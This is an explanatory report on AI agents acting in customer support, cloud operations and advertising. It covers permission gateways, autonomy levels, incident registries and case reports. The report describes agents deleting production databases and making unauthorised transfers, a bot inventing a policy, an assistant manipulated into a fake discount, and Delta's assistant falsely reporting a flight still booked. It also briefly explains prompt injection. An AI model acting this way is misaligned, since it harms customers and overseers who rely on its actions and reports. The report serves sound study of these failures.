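# AI agents in customer support, cloud operations and advertising: the incident evidence so far

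## What agents are allowed to do in support, cloud operations and advertising

An AI agent is a software system that uses a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) to take actions as well as write answers. For example, it can pay a customer's refund instead of just explaining how to request one, as a chatbot would. Companies now use agents to close support tickets (recorded requests for help from customers and employees), diagnose and repair the cloud systems that customers depend on, and run advertising campaigns. Some companies let the agent finish the job without anyone approving each step. How much can go wrong then depends on which systems the agent can access and who, if anyone, must approve its actions first.

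### How an agent acts

An agent's model only produces text, so it can't pay anyone or restart a server by itself. A separate program, the orchestrator, gives it a list of tools, which are operations in other software, such as looking up an order, issuing a refund or changing a daily budget. The model reads the request, then writes the name of a tool and the values to send to it. The orchestrator makes the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then picks another tool or stops. Many of these connections now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format in which a software company can offer its tools to any model.

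Every call carries a credential, a key or token that shows whose authority the call is made under. The receiving system checks the credential but not the reasoning behind the call, so a confused agent with a valid key gets the same access as a careful one. In advertising, the credential is typically a token separate from the advertiser's own login. The advertiser can limit or revoke the token, but whoever holds it has all the access it covers, as the marketing head of the ad network PropellerAds points out in TechRadar's *Where should AI agents stop and human judgement begin?* In December 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, announced a service that gives every agent and sub-agent its own verifiable identity, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines* (2026).

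### Three ordinary tasks

A support agent might handle a refund request from a customer whose kettle arrived broken. The agent reads the message, the order record and the shop's refund policy, then calls the payment system and closes the ticket. Once the money has reached the customer's card, the shop can't simply take it back. A customer who is wrongly refused a refund will probably complain within days, but one who gets too much has no reason to write in, so the error surfaces only when somebody reconciles the accounts, if at all. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* also lists the case of an agent that looks up one customer's data while serving another, and no later correction makes that data private again.

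When a faulty software release causes errors in production, the live systems that customers use, an agent can investigate the cause. In a worked example from AWS, an agent responds to an alarm, tests one explanation after another, and finds that a recent code change has pushed a database past its write limit. It posts the analysis to the team's Slack channel, identifies the change, and suggests either adding database capacity or rolling back (returning to the earlier working version). All of this takes under five minutes. If the agent also performed the rollback, it would be changing production. A mistaken rollback is often easy to reverse because the team can deploy the new version again, and the original alarms will usually show within minutes whether the repair worked. But AWS's *Recover from failed changes* warns that not every change is reversible. For example, if the new version has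 already deleted customer records, a rollback won't restore them.

In the advertising task, which looks the most harmless, a shop runs two campaigns and asks its agent to move money toward the better one. The agent reads what each campaign spent and sold, then changes the daily budgets in the live ad account. Anyone can reset the budgets in seconds, though the money already spent on ads is gone. An extra zero will show up in the next day's spending, and a spend cap enforced by the ad platform would limit the loss. A bad judgement is much harder to see. *Agentic Ad Buying via MCP*, a blog post by the agency Davies Meyer, argues that an agent optimises the metric available to it, usually the sales that the platform credits to its own ads, and so drifts toward showing ads to people who would have bought anyway. The reported results then improve even though the shop gains nothing. To detect this,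 the shop would have to withhold ads from some regions and compare sales. Davies Meyer sells agent set-ups and has an interest in making governance sound difficult, but the argument holds for anything that optimises on a platform's own numbers.

### From advice to acting alone

In each of these tasks, the company decides how much the agent can do on its own. The agent may only advise, leaving the work to a person. It may act after approval, preparing the exact change and waiting for someone to accept it. It may act with later review, making the change itself before a person checks the log or a sample of cases. Or it may act alone with no routine check, so people discover its errors through their consequences.

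Researchers have graded machines this way for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operated undersea equipment. For language-model agents, Feng and colleagues' *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the approver level, the agent asks the user only when it fails, reaches a risky step or meets a condition the user set in advance, and it does everything else without approval. An observer can read the activity log but can intervene only with an emergency stop.

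*Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (2026) assigns levels by action instead. The lowest levels cover observing and drafting, followed by preparing a change for approval, then "bounded" execution of reversible or low-risk actions within a budget, and finally high-impact work whose risk the company has explicitly accepted. This fits the refund desk better, because one agent can act at two levels in the same conversation. In VentureBeat's *AWS goes beyond prompt level safety with automated reasoning in AgentCore*, an AWS representative describes a support agent that may grant refunds up to $100 and must escalate anything higher to a person.

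*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats autonomy as the amount of work an agent does between one point of human involvement and the next, which the company sets when it deploys the agent. Autonomy is therefore not a property of the model, and the same model on the same task can fail differently in two companies.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the public documentation of 30 agents, found that deployed enterprise agents often leave the user a role between consultant and observer. Six of the 30 can start work in response to an event such as a new email or a database change, and run with no person involved. Twenty document some way to pause or stop the agent. On some enterprise platforms, the only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. The Index relied on published material, so it records what the products permit,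 and individual customers may set tighter limits.

### Instructions and permissions

Suppose a shop wants a person to decide every refund above $100. It can put that rule in the agent's prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each request, or it can place a check between the agent and the payment system that rejects any larger refund. Both usually give the same result, but the rule in the prompt can fail. The model reads its instructions and the customer's message as one stream of text and doesn't reliably separate orders from data, so a customer can plant an instruction in the message (a prompt injection). The model can also get the rule wrong without any such attack. The check is ordinary code that compares the refund amount with the limit, and no wording in the message can change that comparison.

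Amazon launched a product of this type, Policy in AgentCore, in December 2025, using a rule against refunds above $1,000 as its example. The agent's tool calls pass through a gateway, which blocks them by default and allows only those that meet the conditions in the company's rules. According to AWS, if the rules would always forbid a tool, the gateway leaves it off the list of tools that the model receives. A year later AWS added Greenlight, a preview service that helps companies draft such rules and finds conflicts among them, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026).

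However, the rules that set an agent's permissions can contain mistakes. In one AWS example, one rule allows gold-tier customers refunds below $100, and another forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. Prohibitions override permissions, so no gold customer would get a refund. AWS's software can catch this contradiction before the rules go live.

It's less clear that the gateway would catch a subtler problem with another example rule, which refuses refunds more than 90 days after the order date. A false amount wouldn't get around a refund limit, because the payment system pays the amount given in the call. But the order date is also in the tool call, where AWS notes that the model supplies the values. If the model gave a wrong date within the 90 days, the refund would go through unless the payment tool checked the date against the order record. The gateway also can't control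 calls that bypass it, and a $100 limit would allow a $90 refund to the wrong customer.

### Older automation that also acts without asking

Software was changing live systems without approval well before language models. AWS's *OPS06-BP08 Automate testing and rollback* (2022) advised teams to automate rollback to the last good version when a release fails, because manual recovery is slower and introduces errors. Advertisers used bid-management tools with fixed rules, and ad platforms run bidding algorithms that price each ad too fast for anyone to approve.

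These systems differ in how much a person has decided beforehand. An engineer writes a rollback script to restore the previous version when errors pass a certain level. The script may run at a bad moment, but it will never do something else, such as delete a database. A bidding algorithm has more freedom, but it can only set bids. A language-model agent can use any of its tools, in any order, depending on how it interprets a plain-language request. If it misinterprets the request, it can take any action that its credential and the surrounding checks allow.

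Agents often work alongside older automation. mcp.directory's *Meta Ads MCP and CLI* explains that Meta's connectors let an outside agent edit campaigns but don't give it access to Meta's own bidding algorithm. An overspend on Meta can therefore come from an agent's edit or from the platform's bidding, and only the first kind belongs in a record of agent failures.

### The products that grant this authority

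In December 2025 Amazon (2025) announced AWS DevOps Agent, an on-call operations agent, as one of three "frontier agents" able to work for hours or days without intervention. AWS made it generally available on 31 March 2026. The agent starts investigating when an alert comes in and reads from monitoring tools, code repositories and deployment systems. At first, it mostly read and recommended when working unattended. On 25 August 2026 AWS began letting it create or modify a customer's cloud resources on request, a permission that AWS's *What's new* (2026) lists as off by default.

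Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, tested the feature that week. The ready-made role that AWS supplies for the agent covers nearly everything except identity and credential services. This role sets the limit on what the agent can be permitted to do, but each change still needs an operator's approval, after which the agent receives a temporary credential for that operation only. Takayama broke a demonstration network in two ways. The agent repaired a missing network route after one press of the approve button, but it could not restore a deleted firewall rule because AWS did not list that operation as supported. According to AWS documentation that Takayama quotes, the agent also cannot perform deletions, even with the operator's approval.

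AWS has since widened the agent's authority. Its *Document history* (2026) lists expanded actions in GitHub, ServiceNow and PagerDuty on 20 November and, on 2 December, repair plans that run one stage at a time, with instructions for stopping a plan and rolling back its changes. The product is now called AWS Ops Agent, and AWS still promises that nothing runs until the customer approves. A manager at Amazon Ads, however, told AWS that their team had begun experimenting with additional agents that take the diagnosis and ship fixes autonomously.

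From the start, Meta's connectors let models such as Claude and GPT create and edit ads and whole campaigns from plain-language instructions (PPC Land, *Meta opens its ad system to Claude and ChatGPT*). Nico (2026), in *How to Set Up the Meta Ads MCP in 3 Steps*, a software vendor's guide from May, dates the open beta to 29 April and warns that agents get full write access to the live account, with no undo, draft mode or confirmation screen. In July Meta opened the MCP server to any developer with a Meta app. Levitan and Patel (2026), in *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers*, describe rules that developers can now set across many accounts at once, for example to let an agent read performance data but not change budgets. They suggest starting an account in a read-only or approval-required mode and widening access as confidence grows. Advertisers can check what changed by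 having the agent fetch the account's activity log with a tool listed in Meta's *Ads MCP Server* (2026).

### Incidents, near misses and harm

An incident is an event in which a deployed agent's action or output harmed someone or disrupted a service. Realised harm is what a real party suffered as a result, such as a shop losing $900 or its checkout page going down for an hour. A near miss is a failure that was caught or reversed before it hurt anyone, or that a test showed to be possible. If an agent tries to send $900 to the wrong customer and the gateway rejects the call, that's a near miss. It's also a near miss if a researcher tricks a test agent into paying out play money. Such a test demonstrates a weakness, but it doesn't show whether a real shop has ever lost money because of it.

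The two public registries that Wang and colleagues used collect publicly reported cases in which a deployed AI system caused harm or drew controversy. Because a case can be controversial without involving a loss, the researchers had to check the linked reports and discard cases in which the agent had caused no actual failure or harm.

The value of a piece of evidence depends on the question. A well-documented case report can establish that an agent destroyed something and how, but not whether such incidents are common. Registries collect many cases but depend on press coverage, which favours dramatic deletions over small, repeated overpayments. Randomised experiments, which assign the agent to customers or campaigns by chance, are the best way to measure its average effect, but most are too small to catch a rare disaster. Laboratory tests let researchers repeat a disaster as often as they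 like without involving real customers, but the systems tested often have fewer safeguards than live ones. Surveys are limited to what managers remember and are willing to admit.

Companies' own figures are often the only ones that include the total number of refunds or repairs, which is needed to work out a failure rate, and the company chooses what to count as a failure. Forty bad refunds would be a serious problem if the agent had issued a thousand, but might be better than the human staff managed if it had issued ten million.

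## What incident registries have counted

Public incident registries can't supply that total either, because they record only things that went wrong. The Agent Incident Registry covers only AI agents. The AI Incident Database (AIID) covers harm from all kinds of AI, and human editors write its entries. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects AI incidents from the news. In May 2026 the security company Cyera published a one-off count that drew on AIID, the OECD and other sources. The headline numbers range from 188 to about 17,600, mostly because each collection includes different things.

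### How an event becomes an entry

A registry can count an incident only after someone makes it public. A company whose agent deletes its customers' bookings can hardly hide the outage. A security researcher who finds a weakness usually wants to publish it after giving the vendor time to fix it, a practice called responsible disclosure. But a shop whose agent refunds $90 to the wrong customer has little reason to make the mistake public.

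A collector then has to find the event. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including other incident databases, security advisories, researchers' write-ups, the press and court records, and found 602 candidates. To be included, a candidate needed a web page that the team could fetch and a sentence quoted from it that established the event. Another 52 leads failed this test and were left out of the counts. The quotation shows that a source made the claim, but not that the claim is true.

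One deletion can produce a blog post, several news stories and entries in two databases, so the team next merged duplicate reports. They looked for shared sources, shared quotations, matching dates and similar titles, and a curator checked each proposed match. This removed 115 duplicates and left 487 records. Each record covers one event or campaign, whatever its size, so an attack on hundreds of companies counts the same as the loss of one founder's database.

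Finally, the curator labelled each record by who acted, how much the agent did on its own, how the event came to light, and whether a real party was harmed. In June 2025, for example, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on anything in it. The curator labelled this a demonstrated weakness because nobody documented harm to a customer. The Replit agent's deletion of a live database a month later was labelled realised harm. A second person reviewed all 487 records but could see the curator's labels, so the review doesn't measure how often two people working separately would agree. The team marked the answer to "who acted?" as debatable in 113 records.

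### The Agent Incident Registry's results

The registry's catalogue, frozen on 5 September 2026, breaks down like this:

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| In the wild (an attack, attempted attack or misuse seen in live use) | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Responsible disclosure of a weakness | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |
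| All records | 487 | 184 (38%) |

In the few exceptions among the disclosures and demonstrations, the research itself affected outsiders. In one, the researchers' code ran on the machines of 16 people who hadn't agreed to take part.

An agent acted in 380 of the 487 records. In the others, the AI system was the target (69), a person acted on what it wrote (36), or a tester only drew out a response (2). Of the 380, 124 (33%) involved realised harm. But 44 of the 380 concern systems that don't use generative AI, mostly physical machines, and 43 of those involved realised harm. Excluding them leaves 336 records in which a generative system acted, 81 of which (24%) involved realised harm.

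Kumar and colleagues give an interval of 20 to 29% around that figure. It shows how far chance alone might have moved the share if the 336 records were a random draw from a larger pool, which they aren't. A single website may also supply dozens of records. When the team resampled whole websites instead of single records, the interval widened to 15 to 38%.

The registry belongs to Enkrypt AI. The researchers disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, so it benefits from alarming numbers. However, of the four populations they report, they used the one with the lowest share of harm as their main population.

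### Why 24% is not a failure rate

The 336 records include no cases in which an agent worked as intended, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

The 24% mostly reflects how many of the catalogue's records are researchers' findings and how many are field reports. Of the 336 records, 94 describe events in live use, and 78 of those events did harm. The other 242 are disclosures and demonstrations, three of which did harm. If every live event had done harm and no disclosure or demonstration had, the share of records involving harm would be 28%.

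Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), the registry's public page, states that "Counts track who publishes". An independent security-research site, embracethered.com, is the source of 75 of the 336 records, none with realised harm. The share of records with realised harm is 31% without that site and 40% without the ten largest sources. If the site had published twice as many findings, the share would have dropped to about 20% without any change in how agents behaved.

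The true rate of harm per task must be far below 24%, since no business would keep a support agent that did harm on a quarter of its tickets. But the registry has no data to show whether the rate is one harmful task in a thousand or one in ten million.

### Does more autonomy mean more harm?

The registry's most quotable pattern is that realised harm rises with autonomy. The share is 8% both for assistants, which work inside a user's own request, and for agents that need a person's approval for consequential steps. It rises to 24% for semi-autonomous agents, which take several such steps within a task a user gave them, and to 54% for fully autonomous ones. A manager could easily read this as the effect of removing the approval requirement.

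Kumar and colleagues warn against that reading, and their own cell counts show why. The table below adds up the events in live use (attacks, misuse and failures without an attacker) at each level:

| Autonomy shown in the event | Records | With realised harm | Live events | Live events with realised harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 7 (8%) | 6 |
| Approval-gated | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) | 2 |
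| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 40 (24%) | 52 (31%) | 40 |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 32 (54%) | 33 (56%) | 30 |

The share of records with realised harm follows the share of live events almost exactly. Recorded events in live use nearly always did harm, whatever the level of autonomy (six of seven for assistants, 30 of 33 for fully autonomous agents). The levels differ in how their records reached the registry. Responsible disclosures make up 57 of the 83 assistant records but only 20 of the 59 fully autonomous ones.

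The researchers also reweighted the full catalogue so that every level had the same mix of disclosure routes. The shares became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no steady increase. That calculation isn't reliable either, because the approval-gated figure depends on three live events.

Agents that act alone may still do more damage, which would explain why they appear more often in the table's reports from live use. The same pattern would appear if researchers preferred to test popular assistants while journalists preferred stories about agents out of control. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the number of agents in use at each level of autonomy, which nobody has published.

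When an approver rejects a bad refund, there is no incident to report. The registry could therefore hold only a handful of records of incidents where an action needed approval, even if approval prevents a lot of harm. Its notes on safeguards can't show how much approval helps, because the sources contain no information on what the safeguards did in 390 of the 487 cases.

### Cyera's 344 cases

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) counts cases of agents causing harm inside companies. Halamish and Tokarev work for Cyera, which sells data-security software, and their post ends by recommending central control over what agents can access. They gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, drawn from AIID, OECD trackers, the security press and online discussions among practitioners. They used Claude Opus 4.7, with a series of prompts, to clean the records, select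 the relevant cases and sort them, then reviewed the output by hand. This left 344 verified cases, 188 of which involved no outside attacker.

Using a language model as the filter is understandable, since reading 7,246 records is slow. Reviewers who check the model's output can remove cases it wrongly kept, but they won't see the real cases it discarded unless they also check a sample of the rejected records. The post gives no error rate for either kind of mistake.

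Cyera's categories are these:

| Category | Cases |
|---|---|
| Poor access control, bypassed safeguards, privilege escalation | 59 |
| Exposed data and secrets | 22 |
| Real-world damage | 137 |
| – deletion and destroyed code | 65 |
| – disrupted services and physical systems | 30 |
| – silent corruption, such as invented records | 23 |
| – financial harm | 19 |

The three main categories add up to 218, which matches neither 344 nor 188. Some cases may be in two categories, or the total may include some of the cases with an attacker. The post doesn't explain the mismatch, and elsewhere it gives 18 for the exposure category. It's safest to treat the categories as a rough guide to what people report, most often deleted data, and not to rely on the percentages.

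The cases are uneven. Several are GitHub issues, which are complaints that users can file in a program's public tracker without anyone else confirming them. One user wrote that Claude Code, when asked to close a cryptocurrency trade, moved about $1,446 worth of tokens from one of the user's wallets to another. The action was unauthorised, but the transfer itself left the money with its owner. The post also describes three separate agents that got stuck in loops and ran up bills of $47,000 each. The identical sums suggest that these are versions of one story, the kind of duplicate that the Agent Incident Registry's curator checked for by hand.

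### The jump from December 2025

Cyera found 27 cases from January to November 2025, about two and a half a month, and a sharp rise from December. The size of the rise depends on which total the 27 cases belong to. If they are among the 188 cases without an attacker, at most 161 occurred in the six months from December 2025 to May 2026. That would be up to 27 a month, about eleven times the earlier rate.

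The number of reported cases equals the number of tasks agents carry out, times the share that go wrong, times the share of those failures that somebody reports where a collector will look. If the number of tasks tripled and the chance of a report rose a bit less than fourfold, the count would rise elevenfold even if agents were as reliable as before. These multipliers are hypothetical because nobody has measured the real ones, but both quantities were clearly growing.

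Halamish and Tokarev themselves link the jump to companies adopting coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Devin. More users also means more complaints in the trackers that Cyera searched.

The number of recorded incidents also grew. In 2024 AIID held just over 750 incidents, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Wang and colleagues found 1,505 there by 17 June 2026, and by late November its numbering had passed 1,800. Some of that growth is new harm, and some comes from editors searching for more incidents. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) describes how reports of manipulated election videos in Kosovo led to a search of past local coverage, which produced a cluster of Kosovo entries. Atherton asks readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred.

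The one hint in the other direction comes from OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which notes that incidents are getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. This share at least adjusts for the amount of AI news, but the number of news stories is a poor stand-in for the number of tasks, and the monitor covers deepfakes and military drones as well as agents.

Reports of agents damaging company systems rose, and the damage itself probably rose too, because many more agents were working on live systems. Cyera's data don't show that individual agents became more likely to fail, and the failure rate could have fallen over those months.

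### What AIID and the OECD monitor add

AIID is the better source for checking a particular case. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to look for a specific event, someone harmed or nearly harmed, and an AI system without which the harm would probably have turned out differently. Later reports on the same event, including denials, go under the same incident number. For example, *Incident 1442* (AI Incident Database, 2026) covers the AWS outage that reporters attributed to Amazon's Kiro coding tool. It links to Amazon's rebuttal and gives both accounts in its summary. An editor created the entry in April 2026, about four months after the outage.

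The guide's threshold excludes much of what goes wrong in customer support. Ordinary inconvenience, such as an hour spent arguing with a bot, doesn't count as an incident, and neither does routine downtime, even if thousands of people complain about it.

AIID defines near misses more narrowly than the definition given earlier. It counts them only when something outside the system prevented the harm, such as a bank employee stopping a transfer to a scammer. Editors usually leave out events in which a built-in safeguard prevented the harm. A gateway that rejects a mistaken $900 refund would usually produce no entry, so AIID can't show how often such controls work.

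The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a system that processes about 1,000 AI-related news events from around the world each day. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant. A larger one labels the rest as incidents (actual harm), hazards (harm that could plausibly follow) or neither. A third model summarizes each new entry and compares it with the ten most similar existing ones to decide whether to merge them. Articles published more than four days after the monitor first records an event are likely to become a separate entry.

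By mid-September 2026 the OECD monitor had recorded about 17,629 incidents and hazards, but this count should be interpreted with care. On 12 September it created two hazard entries for what looks like the same call by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development. Another entry, *AI Chatbots Posing as Humans Frustrate Consumers* (2024), records general annoyance with support bots. AIID's rules would exclude it because it describes no specific event.

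The automatic summaries need checking too. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* says the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while AIID's title for the same event says only that it reportedly tried to delete them.

The collections draw on one another, so adding their totals would count some incidents more than once. One incident, in which a coding agent deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS, appears in Cyera's post, in AIID and in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Each collection also misses many incidents. Wang and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in the title in AIID and AIAAIC, another public repository. They found 16 in AIID and 20 in AIAAIC, but only six appeared in both.

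One repository lists 16 incidents and the other lists 20, with 6 appearing in both. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from how many tagged fish turn up in a second catch, and the same calculation here (16 × 20 ÷ 6) gives about 53 incidents, of which 23 are in neither repository. The estimate is crude because both repositories draw on much the same press, which pushes the figure too low, while differences in how editors word their titles could push it too high. It also covers only incidents that somebody made public, so it leaves out, for example, a wrong refund recorded only in a shop's own accounts.

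### Counting by job

None of these collections allows a reliable count of incidents in customer support, cloud operations or advertising. The Agent Incident Registry sorts its records by technical surface. One of its twelve surfaces, "autonomous ops", sounds close to cloud operations. A support agent could fall under either enterprise assistants or consumer chatbots, and advertising has no category.

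The OECD monitor does label entries by business function, but the labels don't help identify relevant incidents. In September 2026 it listed a legal settlement over social media's harm to teenagers under "marketing and advertisement", and worries about Meta's personal assistant, Muse, under customer service.

AIID's tags have a similar problem. The *Enterprise AI systems* tag groups Amazon's abandoned hiring tool with insurance denials and leaked health records. The *AI agent systems* tag is more relevant, but it includes many cyberattacks and security tests in which models broke into real companies. It would also miss the Kiro outage, because that entry lists only Kiro and the affected AWS service as the systems involved. Wang and colleagues combined product names, tags and title words in their search, but a check of 280 records they had not selected still found 23 agent incidents.

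Reading the titles does give a minimum. AIID has at least four entries on customer support:

- PayPal's assistant told a customer about a declined transaction that never happened, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 748*.
- The Australian supermarket Woolworths had a bot that told callers about its "angry mother", a case that AIID takes from CX Today's *Woolworths “Angry Mother” AI Chatbot Sparks Concerns Over Misleading Responses* (2026).
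- A BMW dealership's chatbot in Toronto reportedly made a mistaken buyback offer.
- Meta's support bot reportedly enabled attackers to take over well-known Instagram accounts.

Going by the titles, only the Meta bot did more than write something wrong.

The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* lists at least five incidents involving live computer systems. They concern Replit, PocketOS, Kiro, the course platform DataTalks.Club, and a software engineer's production database that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly deleted. Most involve coding tools. None of the five titles describes an on-call agent that responded badly to an alarm or started a mistaken rollback.

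AIID's most recent roundup lists no incidents involving an agent that buys ads. It covers 148 entries that AIID added between May and July 2026 and groups 11 of them as agentic, cybersecurity or operational cases. One of the 11 concerns the Meta support bot. The advertisements that appear elsewhere in the roundup are scammers' deepfakes of public figures.

That zero is weak evidence that ad-buying agents are safe. An advertiser who loses a few thousand dollars to a bad budget change has little reason to announce it, and may not know whether the agent or the platform's own bidding caused the loss. Atherton and McGregor note that a lack of records doesn't show that a sector has no incidents. They expect AIID to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies and spectacular events, and to miss harm that stays inside private organisations. Misspent ad budgets are usually private and unspectacular,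 so AIID is likely to miss them.

### What a rate would require

AI incident tracking is usually compared with aviation safety. Basu's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* quotes McGregor, who launched AIID, as saying that the US government "knows on a per mile basis how safe it is to fly". It knows this because it has both accident reports and the number of miles flown. Reports alone aren't enough, even in aviation. Kumar and colleagues point out that NASA warns that reports to its voluntary flight safety system can't show how often a problem occurs.

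For agents, the equivalent of miles would be the number of refunds issued, repairs carried out and budgets changed, preferably split by whether a person approved them. Companies have these numbers in their logs. A coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, is drafting rules under which members would disclose certain agent mishaps and keep detailed records of them, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Disclosure should reveal some hidden failures, and the counts will probably jump again at first. To turn the counts into a rate, members would also have to publish how many tasks their agents completed.

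## Case reports from customer support

A single case can at least show how a support system went wrong, who lost money and whether anyone put it right. The public cases differ mainly in what the system could do. In the best-known cases, the bot could only write to customers, so the damage depended on what they did after reading its answer. In more recent cases, agents could change a booking or an account, so a customer could lose something without acting on the answer.

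### False answers

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its support chatbot about the airline's reduced fares for people who have had a death in the family. The bot wrote that people who had "already travelled" could still claim the lower fare by sending in a form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". Air Canada did not allow claims after travel, and the bot's answer linked to a page on the airline's site that stated this rule.

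Moffatt paid 794.98 Canadian dollars to fly out and 845.38 to fly back, applied for the refund within a week, and spent months emailing the airline. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the bot had used "misleading words" and said Air Canada had noted the problem so it could update the bot. The airline still didn't pay, so Moffatt took it to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, British Columbia's online small-claims body. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal's decision, describes these events.

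Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". Later accounts, such as PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), present Rivers's paraphrase as the airline's own statement.

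Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the company owed the customer a duty of care, made a false or misleading statement, and was careless in making it, and that the customer reasonably relied on the statement and lost something as a result. Air Canada's best argument was that the customer's reliance was unreasonable, since the correct rule was one click away. Rivers answered that customers have no reason to know that one part of a company's website is accurate and another isn't, and shouldn't have to check one against the other. The airline also cited the terms of its contract with passengers, but that defence failed because it never gave the tribunal a copy.

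The award was the difference between what Moffatt paid and what two bereavement fares would have cost. An employee had told Moffatt on the phone that the fare was about $380 each way, and Air Canada offered no other figure, so Rivers used that one and added taxes and fees. The result was $650.88 in damages. With $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, Air Canada had to pay $812.02. (Rivers made two slips of $10 in the addition, both in the airline's favour. By the tribunal's own component figures, the damages should have been $670.88.)

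It's doubtful that this was a language-model failure. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the bot worked, and the conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The bot's answer may have come from an outdated script. How the bot worked made no difference to the legal question, because Rivers held the airline responsible for wrong information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

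The support bot at Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, is a clearer example of a model inventing something. In April 2025 users found that Cursor logged them out when they switched between computers. One of them wrote to support and got an email from "Sam", a bot, saying that Cursor was designed for "one device per subscription as a core security feature", as eWeek quotes it. Cursor had no such rule. The user posted the answer on Reddit, where other programmers, many of whom work on several machines, took it as confirmation of a new policy.

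About three hours later, a Cursor representative replied in the thread that the company had no such policy and that the answer had come from an AI support bot, according to dev.ua. Michael Truell, a co-founder, later apologised. The company corrected the bot's email quickly, but it did so on Reddit, so anyone who had received the same email and didn't follow the thread would have gone on believing it.

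It is hard to say how many customers Cursor lost because of the mistake. Fortune describes a wave of cancellations, while dev.ua mentions several users who announced on Reddit that they were leaving. The AI Incident Database says only that the incident reportedly led to cancellations. The logouts were also a real fault, and some people might have left because of those. But the bot made things worse by telling customers that the logouts were deliberate, which gave them a reason to cancel rather than wait for a fix.

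### An invented discount

In February 2026, the owner of a small British online shop described on Reddit how the shop's chat assistant had made up a discount code for a customer. The shop had used the assistant for more than six months to answer questions and take order details between 6 p.m. and 9 a.m. One night, the customer talked to it for about an hour. According to Sing Tao Headline's *AI客服传「自作主张」生成两折优惠 英国小店取消订单 恐陷入法律纠纷* (2026), the customer claimed to be testing its arithmetic, praised its answers, and steered the conversation to discounts on a hypothetical order. The discount started at 25% and eventually reached 80%. The customer then placed an order worth more than £8,000.

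The owner found the order, cancelled it and refunded the customer in full. The customer objected, gave the shop three days to honour the price, and threatened to go to small-claims court. The shop's rules required a person to approve every discount, and the owner said the assistant had no power to make financial decisions. That seems to have been technically true, since the discount code didn't exist in the shop's system. Vedomosti's *Искусственная помощь* (2026) reports that the customer paid 20% of the total and attached a screenshot of the chat. Neither account explains how the checkout accepted a fifth of the price.

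Both newspapers rely on the owner's anonymous post, so their reports are weak evidence that the event happened as described. If it did, it was a near miss, because a person checked the order before shipping and the goods never left the shop. If the assistant had been able to issue working codes and the warehouse had shipped automatically, the shop would have lost several thousand pounds overnight and would have had to decide whether to sue.

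### Delta Concierge

Delta Concierge is an assistant in Delta Air Lines' phone app. When Delta released it to a limited group of customers in October 2025, it mainly answered questions about topics such as gates, seats and loyalty status. During 2026 Delta also let it perform transactions, including cancelling a trip when a customer asks.

On 3 August 2026 a frequent flyer complained on X about what Concierge had done to her booking, and the travel blog View from the Wing (2026) went through her screenshots. She had used miles to book a round trip between New York and Los Angeles, and wanted to cancel the outbound flight and keep the flight home. Concierge replied that it had cancelled the first flight and that "your LAX to JFK flight remains booked".

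The refund confirmation listed both flights and had the word "null" in place of a refund number. Delta had returned all 32,400 miles and the full $11.20 in taxes. She contacted Delta's reservations staff. By her account, they said they couldn't help, and expected her to pay almost twice as much for a one-way ticket home.

All of this comes from one passenger and the documents she posted. Neither the blog's article nor Delta's announcement about Concierge a week later contains a reply to her. But the case doesn't depend much on her memory, because the screenshots, if genuine, show Delta's assistant and its refund record contradicting each other about the same booking. An unclear request from her wouldn't explain that.

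View from the Wing suggests how it may have happened. A round trip can be a single ticket, so dropping the first flight and keeping the second may mean exchanging the ticket for a new one, possibly at a new price. Apparently, either Concierge sent a cancellation for the whole ticket or Delta's systems treated its request as a full cancellation. The model then described the change the passenger had asked for, without checking what the reservation system had done.

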